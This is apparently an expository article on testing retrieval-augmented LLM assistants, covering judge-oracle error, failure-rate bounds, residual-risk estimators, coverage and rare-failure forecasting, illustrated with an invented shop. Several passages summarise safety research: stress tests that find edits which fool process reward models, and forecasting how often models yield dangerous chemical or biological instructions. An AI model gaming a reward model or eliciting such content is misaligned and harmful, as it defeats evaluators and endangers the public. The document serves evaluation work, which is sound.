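These figures are not comparable because each comes from different answers and a different standard of truth. The metamorphic tests have an advantage because the system had answered every question correctly before the change, so an answer that stays the same nearly always still matches the reference. On the financial datasets, where the answers are single numbers, the tests' F1 was 1.000, which Kim and colleagues say is to be expected.

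Two of the paper's authors also labeled 100 random pairs of answers, and each agreed with the judge on 93% to 95% of them. However, only four of the pairs were violations, far too few to show how often a reported violation is real. In seven of the eight disagreements, the judge treated two answers as equivalent and the authors did not, as with "late 2023" and "September 12, 2023". This suggests that the judge is more likely to miss a change than to report one that isn't there.

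An F1 of 0.71 does not show which error the navigation judge makes more often. Precision and recall could both be 71%, or the judge could catch every failure with a precision of only 55%, so that nearly half of its reports would be false. The score also comes from only thirty answers, which GPT-4o-mini both generated and judged. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* reports that the same model reached 0.96 as the judge for the car controls and 0.79 for harmful requests. A judge's accuracy in one application is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in another.

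The ten raters did not always agree. Sorokin and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.62 for whether an answer addressed the request, 0.69 for whether it offered a next step and 0.43 for how direct it was. If raters use the three grades equally often, two of them agree by chance a third of the time, and a kappa of 0.43 means that they agree about 62% of the time. An answer can fail for lack of directness alone, even though raters agreed least about directness.

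Human labels can be wrong as well. Yu and colleagues relabelled 2,675 answers from RAGTruth, a widely used test set, and found about 1.7 times as many answers with unsupported or contradicted claims as the original labels had. If the judge catches an error that a human labeller missed, the comparison counts the correct verdict as a false alarm, so the judge's measured precision is too low.

### Does RAG-TESTER's lead survive?

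RAG-TESTER reported 1,340 more failures than its baseline, a lead of 6.6%. At a precision of 80.6%, about 8,100 of the two methods' 41,926 reports are false alarms, six times the size of that lead. If false alarms are equally common in both lists, RAG-TESTER still found 6.6% more true failures. But Maiztegui and colleagues drew a single sample from the combined lists, so they did not measure whether the false alarm rates are equal.

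A small difference in precision between the two methods would remove RAG-TESTER's lead. If precision were 78% for RAG-TESTER and 83% for the baseline, both would have found the same number of real failures, and the overall precision would still be about 81%. Even a separate check of 190 reports from each list would be too small to rule this out, because it would measure the difference only to within about eight percentage points. The 24.5% lead on the OpenAI models is safer, because removing it would take a precision of about 73% for RAG-TESTER and 91% for the baseline, if the overall precision is the same for those models.

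The difference could also favour RAG-TESTER, because only RAG-TESTER used unanswerable questions, and a wrong answer to one of those may be easier for a judge to recognise.

The ground truth is also uncertain, because four language models decided 376 of the 382 cases and people reviewed only the six where the models were unclear. Nobody checked the answers that had passed, so the number of missed failures is unknown.

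### Why rare failures produce mostly false reports

Suppose the shop runs 1,000 tests and the assistant answers 2% of them wrongly. The oracle detects 90% of wrong answers and raises a false alarm on 5% of correct ones.

- Of the 20 wrong answers, it reports 18.
- Of the 980 correct answers, it reports 49.

The shop gets a list of 67 failures, of which only 18, or 27%, are real. The oracle makes few errors on any one answer, but there are 49 times as many correct answers as wrong ones for it to misjudge. With the same oracle, precision depends heavily on how often the assistant fails:

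| Wrong answers | Reported failures | Real failures among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67 | 18 | 27% |
| 10% | 135 | 90 | 67% |
| 30% | 305 | 270 | 89% |

As a team improves its assistant, a growing share of the reported failures will be false, even if the oracle stays the same.

RAG-TESTER's precision of 80.6% was measured on systems that failed often, since the judge reported a failure in 29% of all answers. The judge wrongly flagged at least 7.4% of the correct answers, and a higher share if it also missed failures, because there would then be fewer correct answers. If the same 7.4% rate applied to an assistant that fails 2% of the time, 1,000 tests would produce about 72 false alarms and at most 20 real failures, a precision of 22% at best.

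If the tests are a random sample and both error rates are known, the shop can correct the total. The reported rate is 6.7%, so the true rate is (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 2%. The correction does not identify which 18 of the 67 reports are real.

### How a search exploits the judge's errors

The calculation above assumes that false alarms are spread evenly over all questions. Suppose instead that the judge handles slang poorly and rejects half of the good answers to questions that contain slang, but only 1% of other good answers. If 8% of randomly chosen questions contain slang, the overall false-alarm rate is still about 5%.

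A search keeps the questions whose answers get low scores, so its questions contain more and more slang. Once 80% of them contain slang, the false-alarm rate is about 40%. If the assistant still answers only 2% of questions wrongly, 1,000 tests yield about 412 reported failures, but still 18 real ones. A tester who looks only at the number of reported failures would conclude that the search works six times as well as random testing.

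The search might equally have found a subject on which the assistant really fails. Wrong answers would then become more common in the tests, and precision would rise. The scores look the same either way, so a rising failure count is not evidence that the search has found a weakness in the assistant.

Misses also misdirect the search. If the judge gives a fluent but wrong answer a high score, the program discards the question and moves away from a real failure region.

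For harmful requests, but not for navigation, Sorokin and colleagues used a graded score during the search and a yes-or-no verdict afterwards. They used GPT-4o-mini for both, so the verdict may repeat many of the errors that guided the search. The navigation judge's F1 of 0.71 was measured on 30 answers that did not come from a search, so it probably overstates the judge's accuracy during one.

### When a failure does not happen again

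Even when a verdict is correct, the assistant may seldom give that wrong answer, and a few runs give only a rough estimate of how often it fails. If one of five runs on the same input fails, the observed failure rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.5% to 72%. Ten failures in 50 runs also give a rate of 20%, but the interval is 10% to 34%.

Questions selected because they failed once will, on average, fail less often when the tester reruns them. Suppose 900 of the shop's questions each fail 2% of the time and another 100 each fail half the time. If the assistant answers every question once, about 18 questions from the large group and 50 from the small one fail. When the tester reruns these 68, only about 25 fail again. This drop doesn't mean the assistant has improved, because some of the 68 questions failed the first time by chance.

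Discarding every question that passes the rerun would lose half of the 50 unreliable ones. It is better to run each question five more times and keep those that fail at least once, which retains about 48 of the 50 unreliable questions and only two of the other 18. The original failure should not count, because every question on the list has one.

The judge's verdict can vary too. Kim and colleagues ran their judge five times on each of 100 cases, with the answers unchanged, and it gave the same verdict every time in 94 of them. This agreement does not prove the verdicts correct, since a judge that misinterprets slang may do so in every run. In the STELLAR tests, running the judge several times did not significantly improve accuracy.

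### A second oracle and human review

Correcting an oracle's consistent errors requires a second oracle that makes different errors. Suppose the shop passes its 67 reports to a second oracle with the same error rates, and the two err independently. The second oracle confirms about 16 of the 18 real failures and two or three of the 49 false alarms, so precision rises from 27% to about 87%. But if the second oracle repeats half of the first's false alarms, about 24 remain and precision is only 40%.

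A second language model may have learnt from similar text and so make similar mistakes. A different kind of check, such as comparing a deadline promised in the answer with the shop's own table of deadlines, is more likely to err independently. The second check should be used only after the search ends. If its score helps select questions, the search will favour those that both checks get wrong.

Rechecking the reported failures cannot find failures that the first oracle missed, so people need to review random samples of both passes and failures. They can estimate the oracle's precision from the failures and how much it misses from the passes. The reviewers should work from the shop's pages, not just the retrieved text, so that they notice when chunk 13 is missing.

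When failures are rare, a reviewer has to read many passed answers to find the ones the oracle missed. In the example with 67 reports, the other 933 answers passed, and only two of them are wrong. A reviewer who reads 100 random passes has about a 20% chance of seeing either one. If all 100 are correct, the 95% upper limit for the share of passes that are wrong is about 3%. That allows for up to 28 wrong answers among the 933, more than the 18 that the oracle found.

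## What does a search prove about the failures it did not find?

Suppose people have checked every report from the shop's latest search, and none of its 1,000 tests exposed a real failure. The shop wants to conclude that its assistant is reliable and could make any of four claims, each of which requires its own evidence.

| Claim | In the shop | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| A failure exists | "The assistant once promised a refund for opened headphones" | One wrong answer, confirmed against the shop's pages |
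| The tests visited a given share of the cells | "We tested eight of nine cells" | A fixed grid and a log of the tests |
| The failure rate in use is below a bound | "Fewer than 1% of customers' questions get a wrong answer" | A random sample from the use distribution and a reliable oracle |
| No failure exceeds a given severity | "No question gets a wrong answer more than one time in ten" | An upper limit that holds for every possible question, tested or not |

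A search can prove that a failure exists, because one confirmed wrong answer is enough. If it finds none, failures may still exist. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) contrasts this with formal verification, where a verifier that finishes without finding a counterexample has proved that the program has the required property for all inputs.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes debug testing, which looks for faults, from acceptance testing, which measures reliability. Debug testing is like driving practice in which the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres the learner finds hard, while acceptance testing is like the driving test.

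The number of faults is a poor guide to reliability because some faults hardly ever cause a failure. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once every 5,000 years on average. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

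### 300 questions without a failure

The shop can bound the failure rate in use by testing the assistant on questions drawn at random from those that customers ask. If *p* is the probability that the assistant answers such a question wrongly, *n* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 tests, that probability is 0.2% if *p* is 2%, and about 5% if *p* is 1%.

By convention, statisticians rule out values of *p* that would make such a result less than 5% likely. The bound is therefore the value at which

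(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

With no failures in 300 tests, the bound on the failure rate is 1%. With one failure it rises to about 1.6%, and with two to about 2.1%.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that bounding the failure rate at one in a billion runs takes about three billion runs without a failure. It also describes how to reduce that number by proving part of the input space correct and sampling only the rest. Suppose the shop answers 90% of questions from a fixed table and has checked every entry. If 300 random questions from the other 10% all pass, the bound on the failure rate for that group is 1%, so the overall bound is 10% of 1%, or 0.1%.

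The formula assumes that the tests are independent. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports a system in which language models translate descriptions into a formal engineering notation and correct their output until a checker accepts it. All 604 cases succeeded, which gives a bound of about 0.5% on the failure rate. But the cases come from four models, and 604 is four times 151. If each model received the same 151 prompts, a prompt that is hard for one model is probably hard for the others. In the extreme case, where all four always succeed or fail together, the bound would be 3/151, or about 2%.

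Zhao lists further assumptions. The system must stay the same, so the shop's bound may no longer hold once someone adds a page to the collection. The oracle must be accurate. If it misses one wrong answer in ten, the 1% bound becomes about 1.1%. The bound applies only to the users whose questions the shop sampled. A customer who buys only headphones may meet far more failures than the average customer.

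The assistant can also have a low average failure rate and still fail every time on one subject. If questions about opened headphones make up 0.5% of use, a random sample of 300 questions has a 22% chance of containing none.

Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. A version with a true failure rate of 1% passes all 300 tests about 5% of the time. If a team tries 20 versions with that rate, each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The team cannot then apply the 3/*n* bound to the version that passed as though it had been the only one tried.

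### Why the bound does not apply to a search

An adaptive search draws its questions from a different distribution than users' questions, and each question depends on earlier results. If the shop's 1,000 tests all descend from seeds about batteries and delivery, passing them is no evidence about questions on opened headphones, and 3/1,000 is not a bound on the failure rate in use.

A search that tries to cause failures and finds none is arguably stronger evidence of reliability than a random sample with no failures, if the questions it tests fail at least as often as customers' questions do. But a search can also use most of its tests on easy questions, for instance because its score barely varies between questions or its starting questions omit a subject. A tester who sees only passes therefore can't tell whether the assistant is robust or the search was poor.

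Dependence between tests would be a problem even if their subjects matched those of real use. Suppose the 1,000 tests consist of 20 randomly drawn questions with 50 paraphrases of each, and all 50 paraphrases of a question pass or fail together. The tester then has only 20 independent results, and the bound is about 14% instead of 0.3%.

### How likely is a new kind of failure?

Random tests that do find failures raise another question: how likely is the next test to reveal a kind of failure that the tester has not yet seen? Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed an estimate for such problems while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. The Good-Turing estimate is

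(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of tests).

Suppose the shop runs 1,000 random customer questions and finds 30 failures of eight kinds. Three of the kinds occurred only once, so the next question has an estimated 3/1,000 (0.3%) chance of revealing a new kind.

This works because a test picked at random from the 1,000 can stand in for the next one. The probability that it showed a kind of failure absent from the other 999 is 3/1,000, since only three tests were the sole examples of their kind.

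The estimate gives the combined probability of all unseen kinds of failure, not their number. A chance of 0.3% could come from one kind or from a hundred much rarer ones. The estimate also depends on how the tester sorts failures into kinds. If the shop counted each of the 30 failures as a separate kind, the estimate would be 3%.

Böhme brought this method into fuzzing by comparing testers with ecologists, who estimate how many rainforest species their sample has missed. A fuzzing campaign often finds no failures, and the estimate for new kinds of failure is then zero, even if the campaign was short. Böhme therefore counts something that every test produces, such as its path through the program. If new paths have become rare, new failures should be rare too.

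Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, write the argument as a chain:

probability of a new bug ≤ probability of reaching new code ≤ expected number of new pieces of code.

The Good-Turing estimate measures the last quantity, and it can be much too high when one test reaches many new pieces of code at once. In one of Lee and Böhme's invented examples, the 100th test enters a long, unexplored part of a program. The number of pieces seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate becomes 10.21, which is too high to be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one such piece. Three of the 100 tests do, so their estimate is 3%.

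The same correction would matter for chunks. Suppose 50 questions to the shop's assistant retrieve 12 chunks exactly once each, and all 12 come from five of those questions. The original formula gives an estimate of 12/50, or 24%, and the corrected one gives 5/50, or 10%.

On eight real programs tested with random inputs, the corrected estimate's median error was about one fifth of the original's. Both estimates were still far above the actual probability of a new bug. On four programs with known bugs, the corrected estimate was roughly 40 to 350 times too high. A tester who relied on it would test much longer than necessary but would not become overconfident.

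This safety margin may not apply to a retrieval-augmented system. The chain depends on new bugs coming with new code, but the shop's generator can fail on three chunks it has already handled correctly. "I've opened my headphones" and "I haven't opened my headphones" may retrieve the same chunks, and the assistant may answer only one of them wrongly. The chance of retrieving a new chunk is therefore not an upper limit on the chance of a new failure.

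### Correcting the estimate for adaptive tests

The Good-Turing estimate also assumes that every test comes from the same distribution. A search changes its distribution whenever it adds a seed, to make discoveries more likely. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the result adaptive bias. They found that ordinary estimates were substantially too low for fuzzers that use feedback, and that an engineer might have to test orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated risk.

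They proposed two kinds of correction. The reset estimator counts only the pieces of code that the program has seen once since it last added a seed. The mean local estimator calculates a separate estimate for each seed and weights it by the probability that the program will choose that seed next. In the shop, the calculation might look like this:

| Seed | Chance of being chosen | Tests from this seed | Chunks seen once | Local estimate |
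|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened headphones | 50% | 40 | 2 | 2/40 = 0.05 |
| Return postage | 30% | 18 | 0 | 1/(18 + 2) = 0.05 |
| Batteries, just added | 20% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The weighted sum is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.24. The formula gives an untried seed the highest possible value, so the battery seed accounts for most of the total.

Lee and Böhme tested both corrections on the same eight programs, this time with feedback. On average, the reset estimator was too low by a factor of about 2,600, and the mean local estimator was too high by a factor of about 70. Counting tests instead of pieces of code reduced the mean local estimator's error to a factor of about 33. An estimate 33 times too high is safe, but a tester could hardly use it to decide when to stop.

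Some researchers have suggested waiting until late in the search, when the number of pieces of code that have appeared exactly once equals the number that have appeared exactly twice, because feedback should have little effect by then. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues published a plan to test this idea, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, in February 2026, before they had results. They note that adaptive bias might shrink, level off or grow again during a search.

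Even a perfect correction would give only the probability that the search's next test finds something new. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) interprets this as the chance that an attacker with no more resources and no more efficient a tool than the tester finds a vulnerability the tester missed. This is useful in security work, but the shop wants to know about its customers, who don't choose their questions the way a search does.

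### Does more coverage mean more faults found?

Testers of ordinary software have long used coverage, such as the share of a program's statements that the tests run, as a substitute for measuring risk. Many studies have examined whether test suites with higher coverage find more faults. Suite size complicates the comparison, because 1,000 tests will usually cover more code and find more faults than ten, even if coverage itself makes no difference.

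Inozemtseva and Holmes compared 31,000 test suites for five Java systems. *Silent Success* (2026) reports that they found a low to moderate correlation between coverage and fault detection after controlling for suite size, and concluded that developers should not use coverage as a quality target. Their study used artificial faults inserted by a program. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) reports that Kochhar and colleagues used the development history of two large systems and found a moderate correlation in one and a strong correlation in the other.

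The replication study *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (July 2026) compared the coverage and mutation scores of test suites written by language models with the real bugs those suites found. The correlations were below 0.5 over all suites and typically below 0.2 among suites written by the same model. The averages for whole models were much more closely related, so coverage helped identify which models wrote better tests but was little help in choosing among one model's suites.

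One likely reason for the weak correlations is that a test can run code without checking its result. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) cites a study of Java programs by Zhang and Mesbah, who found that the number of assertions, the statements in a test that check results, correlated strongly with fault detection. Chunk coverage has the same weakness, since a chunk counts as covered even if the oracle passes a wrong answer about it. Low coverage is more informative than high coverage. If the retriever never returned chunk 78 during testing, the tests cannot have shown how the generator handles the battery rule.

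### Why 96% coverage can miss the worst cell

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, August 2026) works out what coverage of a grid can guarantee, whereas correlations describe what usually happens. Its experiments involve no retrieval and concern models that score the steps of a mathematical solution. Shihab and Afrin used MAP-Elites to look for edits that make a correct solution wrong but raise its score, and measured severity by how much the score rose.

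They distinguish three kinds of coverage. The first two are visit coverage (cells tested) and failure coverage (cells with a failure found), which they call visitation coverage and exploit coverage. The third, robustness coverage, is the share of cells for which the tester has a valid upper limit on severity after a repair.

Only robustness coverage supports a guarantee, and it is much harder to obtain. A cell's severity is that of the worst input it contains. If a search finds a question with a 30% chance of a wrong answer, the cell's severity is at least 30%, but another question in the cell may be worse. Repairing the failure and searching again without finding another doesn't provide an upper limit either.

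Suppose the shop nevertheless has valid limits for eight of its nine cells, and severity means the highest probability of a wrong answer for any question in the cell. If the limit is 5% in each of the eight cells and the ninth is unknown, the average severity is at most

(8/9) × 5% + (1/9) × 100% ≈ 16%.

If a share *ρ* of the cells has severity at most *ε*, and no other cell exceeds *U* after the repair, the average severity is at most *ρε* + (1 − *ρ*)*U*. The share of cells with severity above *ε* is at most 1 − *ρ*. The value of *U* must be high enough to cover any damage from the repair, because training a model on one group of failures can make it worse elsewhere.

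The cells can also be weighted by how often customers' questions fall into them. If only 1% fall into the unknown cell, the weighted average is at most 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 6%. Since no question fails more often than the worst one in its cell, this is also an upper limit on the failure rate in use.

No such limit exists for the worst cell. Repairing 96% of the cells, or any share below 100%, does not by itself guarantee any reduction in the worst severity. Shihab and Afrin show this with a simple case in which every cell starts with the same severity and the repair reduces it to zero in all cells but one. The worst severity is then unchanged, however many cells the grid has.

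A simulation shows how large the gap can be in a less extreme case. Shihab and Afrin gave each of 576 cells a known severity, with a few peaks and many low values, and set the highest to 1. MAP-Elites then explored the grid, and the program lowered every cell that MAP-Elites found to a severity of 0.017.

| Tests | Cells covered | Worst severity left |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.00 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 |
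| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.017 |

Doubling the tests from 500 to 1,000 raised coverage by 27 percentage points but didn't change the worst severity. At 96% coverage, the worst severity was still 0.62, about 15 times the 0.04 expected from a proportional decline. The simulation also generously assumed that one visit was enough to repair a whole cell.

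Shihab and Afrin trained a real scoring model on examples of its failures and then ran a new search. The share of problems with a successful attack fell from 15% to between 4% and 7%. The largest increase in score shrank less sharply, from 0.33 to between 0.18 and 0.21.

### Can the distance to the nearest test limit the worst failure?

To limit the worst severity, a tester needs to know how far any possible input can lie from a tested one, and how quickly severity can change over that distance. Shihab and Afrin prove that

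worst severity ≤ *ε* + *L* × *r*.

Here *ε* is the highest severity among the tested inputs. The covering radius *r* is the greatest distance from any possible input to its nearest tested neighbour. The constant *L* limits how much severity can change per unit of distance. Every possible input has a tested neighbour within *r*. That neighbour's severity is at most *ε*, and the input's severity differs from it by at most *L* × *r*, so the input's severity is at most *ε* + *L* × *r*.

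Suppose the shop's tested questions fail at most 5% of the time and *L* is 2. If the radius *r* is 0.1, no question fails more than 25% of the time. If the radius is 0.5, the formula gives a limit of 105%, which rules out nothing.

Both numbers are hard to obtain for text. The word distance between "I've opened my headphones. Can I still get a refund?" and the same question with "I haven't opened" is 0.18. If the assistant always answers one wrongly and the other correctly, *L* is at least 1/0.18, or about 5.5. To show that no question fails more than half the time, the shop would then need a radius of about 0.08. But replacing one word in a question of ten different words moves it by 0.18, so the shop would have to test practically every possible question of that length.

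Measuring distance between embeddings does not solve the problem. When a question's vector crosses the boundary at which chunk 13 drops out of the top three, the probability of a wrong answer can jump from nearly 0 to nearly 1 over a tiny distance, so no finite *L* holds throughout the space. A finite *L* may hold for real sentences, because they do not fill the space, but it could be far too large to be useful. Testing pairs of similar questions gives only a lower limit on *L*, which is the steepest change observed.

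The radius is easier to estimate if the shop leaves out a small share of questions. Suppose it draws 300 new customer questions at random, and each is within 0.2 of a tested question. By the 3/*n* rule, the shop can be 95% confident that a radius of 0.2 covers at least 99% of customers' questions, but it still doesn't know *L*.

Shihab and Afrin put measured values into their formula and warned that the results are not guarantees. For *L* they used the steepest change they observed, 0.46, and they measured distance between the 25 cells of their grid, not between complete solutions. With 5, 10, 15 or 20 cells audited, the radius was 1 and the formula gave 0.48. The result fell to 0.02 only when they included all 25. The largest rise in score the search found was 0.29, so even with 20 cells the formula ruled out little.

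### From targeted tests to a rate in use

Bounding the failure rate in use is more realistic than bounding the worst failure, and targeted tests can contribute if the tester knows how much more often they select some questions than customers ask them. Importance sampling corrects for the difference. Each test receives the weight

*w* = (probability of the question in use) / (probability of the question in testing),

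and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed tests divided by the number of tests. Zhao gives this as an example of how the same tests can serve to find faults and to measure reliability.

Suppose a search suggests that the assistant answers questions about opened goods badly. These questions make up 1% of use, but the shop devotes 500 of 1,000 new tests to them. It draws both halves of the test set at random from customer logs.

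| Questions | Share of use | Share of tests | Weight | Failures in 500 tests | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened goods | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 200 | 4.0 |
| All others | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 5 | 9.9 |

The raw failure rate is 205 out of 1,000, or 20.5%. The weighted rate is 13.9 out of 1,000, or about 1.4%.

Targeting doesn't always make the estimate more accurate. The standard error here is about 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.37 for 1,000 random questions. It is higher because most of the weighted failures come from ordinary questions, and the shop tested fewer of those. If ordinary questions failed only once in 10,000, targeting would reduce the standard error from about 0.20 to 0.05 points. Targeting helps when the targeted questions account for most of the failures in use, which the shop cannot know in advance. Even if all 500 ordinary questions passed, their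 failure rate could be as high as 0.6%.

The tests from the search usually can't be reweighted in this way. The probability that the search tests a given question depends on the seeds, the scores and the language model that wrote the mutation, and nobody can calculate it for the whole search. No weight can make up for questions that the search could never have produced. Sorting the search's questions into cells and weighting the cells doesn't help either, because within each cell, the search favours the questions that the system handles worst. The tester has to draw new questions at random on the subjects that looked suspicious in the search.

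### Forecasting rare failures

A sample without failures contains more information if the tester measures how close each question came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict failures that appear only when a system answers many more questions than the test contained. For each question, they measure the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. They then extrapolate the highest values:

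1. Draw a random sample of questions and measure the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer questions, such as the worst one in 100,000.

The line means that −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose the worst question in 100 fails once in a million runs, and the worst in 1,000 fails once in 10,000. Then −ln *p* falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or to two thirds of its value. It should fall to 6.1 for the worst question in 10,000 and to 4.1 for the worst in 100,000. Those values correspond to failure probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%, even though a test that ran each of the 1,000 questions once would almost certainly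 have found no failures.

The form of the line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) applies it to ordinary programs, to predict the largest difference in resource use between two runs from the differences seen so far.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000.

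Some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off, because the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method that used only the ten highest scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe system.

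The method also assumes that the test questions and the questions the system gets in use come from the same distribution. This was true by design in the experiments, because a language model wrote both sets from the same prompt. The shop could come close by sampling recent customer questions. It could not do so with questions from a search, because their highest values reflect how well the search worked.

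Measuring the probabilities would be a greater obstacle for the shop. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues read the probability of one particular harmful text directly from the model. A wrong answer about headphones can take too many forms for that, so the shop would have to run each question many times and count the errors. If a question fails once in 10,000 runs on average, the shop would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A sample of 1,000 questions would need 30 million runs.

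## How should such a search be used to test a retrieval-augmented system?

Few shops could pay for 30 million runs. With 10,000, a team can still find failures, trace their causes and estimate how often customers encounter them, provided it sets aside separate runs for each task. In the example below, the shop uses 6,000 runs to search for failures, 1,000 to confirm the reported failures and find their boundaries, and 3,000 to test randomly drawn customer questions. All the shop's results are invented.

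### A test with 10,000 runs

Before the first run, the shop freezes the documents, the chunk size, the embedding model, *k*, the prompt and the version of the generator. If it repaired something halfway through, the later runs would test a different assistant. It also defines a failure in writing as an answer that contradicts a current page or leaves out a rule the customer needs to know.

The search starts from 220 seeds. One comes from each of the 100 chunks, 100 come from customer logs, and 20 are about things the pages don't mention, such as repairs. An archive of 50 cells (ten subjects by five types of question) keeps the search from settling on one subject. The assistant answers 2,000 different questions three times each, and the judge model rejects at least two of the three answers for 260 of the questions.

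The team sorts these 260 questions into eight groups by subject and retrieved chunks. It takes five questions from each group and runs each one ten more times to check whether it fails again. People then check all 400 answers against the shop's pages. In four groups, 18 of the 20 sampled questions get a wrong answer at least half the time. In the other four, nearly all the answers are fine and the judge was mistaken, mostly about slang.

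For the last 3,000 runs, the team draws questions from a month of logs it didn't use for seeds, and the assistant answers each question once. The judge rejects 192 answers, and human reviewers find that 45 of them are wrong. The reviewers also read 300 randomly chosen answers that the judge passed and find no errors.

The 45 wrong answers make up 1.5% of the sample, but the true rate could be higher. The sample may contain fewer failures than usual by chance, and 45 in 3,000 is consistent with a rate of up to 2.0%. The judge also misses some failures, and although a check of 300 passed answers found none, up to 1.2% of passed answers could still be wrong. If each limit holds with 97.5% confidence, the shop can be 95% confident that the rate is below their sum, 3.2%. Reading more of the passed answers would lower this limit without any extra runs. If the judge had rejected nothing, the 3/*n*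 rule would have given a limit of 0.1%, but that limit would be valid only if the judge never missed a failure.

| Part of the test | Runs | Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 6,000 | 260 of 2,000 questions reported | These subjects deserve a closer look |
| Confirmation | 400 | 18 of 40 questions fail at least half the time | These failures exist |
| Swapping components | 120 | Causes of four failures | This is the part to repair |
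| Delimiting | 480 | Limits of four failure regions | The failure extends this far |
| Customer questions | 3,000 | 45 confirmed wrong answers | Fewer than 3.2% of customers' questions get a wrong answer |

Only 15 of the 45 wrong answers belong to the four groups the search found. The search therefore missed most of the failures customers encounter, and the other 30 questions are good seeds for the next search. If the shop repairs the assistant before release, it should reserve the 3,000 runs for the repaired version.

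### Which component is at fault?

The team reruns one confirmed failure from each group in three ways. First it puts the correct chunks into the prompt by hand and keeps the generator. Then it restores the retrieved chunks and uses a different generator. Finally it makes both changes. The table shows the number of wrong answers in ten runs.

| Question | No change | Correct chunks | Other generator | Both changes |
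|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sending back the headphones I opened. Who pays the postage, and when do I get my refund?" | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| "My order comes to exactly €50. Is delivery free?" | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| "I'm in Norway. How many power banks can I send back in one parcel?" | 10 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| "Do I get my money back for a lipstick I've tried?" | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The retriever causes the headphones failure, because the answers become correct once chunk 13 is in the prompt. The generator causes the delivery failure, because the right chunk was already in its prompt and it changed "€50 or more" to "over €50".

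Both the retriever and the generator contribute to the power bank failure. Chunk 78 allows two power banks per parcel but only one from abroad, and the retriever returns product descriptions instead of this chunk. When the team supplies chunk 78, the generator still misses the exception in six runs out of ten. A better generator doesn't help without the chunk, so the shop has to fix both components.

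The retriever and the generator also both contribute to the lipstick failure, but here repairing either one is enough. The retriever misses chunk 13, and the generator answers with the 30-day rule instead. The other generator replies that the pages don't answer the question and refers the customer to staff, which the shop accepts. Repairing the retriever is still better for the customer, who then gets an answer.

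A swap can mislead if it changes more than the tester intended. For the headphones question, the correct chunks are 13, 31 and 57, so the swap adds chunk 13 but also removes chunk 12, the 30-day rule. The answers may have improved because a misleading chunk was removed. Rerunning the question with all four chunks would show whether adding chunk 13 is enough. Ten runs can also miss an occasional failure.

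Swapping takes too much work to do for every failure, but logs can help a team choose where to start. In *From Logs to Faults*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026) examined 1,500 runs of five open-source systems, with generators from Llama 3 to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Of 357 wrong answers, 252 (71%) came from runs with a fault before the generator. The earlier fault did not necessarily cause the wrong answer, because some runs had several faults. Judge models assigned all the labels, and nobody checked the test-run labels by hand.

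A tester should also look at some correct answers. In the same set of runs, 202 of the 551 with at least one faulty stage still ended in a correct answer. In the shop, if the retriever missed chunk 12, the generator might still guess "30 days" because many shops have that rule, and the test would pass until the shop changed its deadline.

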